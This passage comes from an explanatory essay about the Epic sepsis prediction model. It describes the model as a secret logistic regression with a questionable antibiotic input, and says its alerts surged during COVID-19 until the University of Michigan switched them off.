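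The model was a logistic regression, not a neural network. It added up weighted facts about a patient, much as the bank's scorecard does. Outsiders could not inspect it because Epic kept the details secret, and a doctor who had seen the list of inputs might have questioned the use of antibiotics as an input before any hospital used the model. The case is therefore good evidence that secrecy and weak validation can do harm, but it is not evidence about models that are opaque even to their makers. There would have been just as much reason to doubt a large neural network with the same published test results.

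The same model also behaved differently when hospital conditions changed. When the COVID-19 pandemic reached the United States in 2020, the daily number of alerts at 24 hospitals rose by 43%, although they had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Some of these alerts may have been correct, since the remaining patients were sicker. But staff had to deal with all of them, and the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off that April. Going back to an earlier version would not have helped, because nobody had changed the model.
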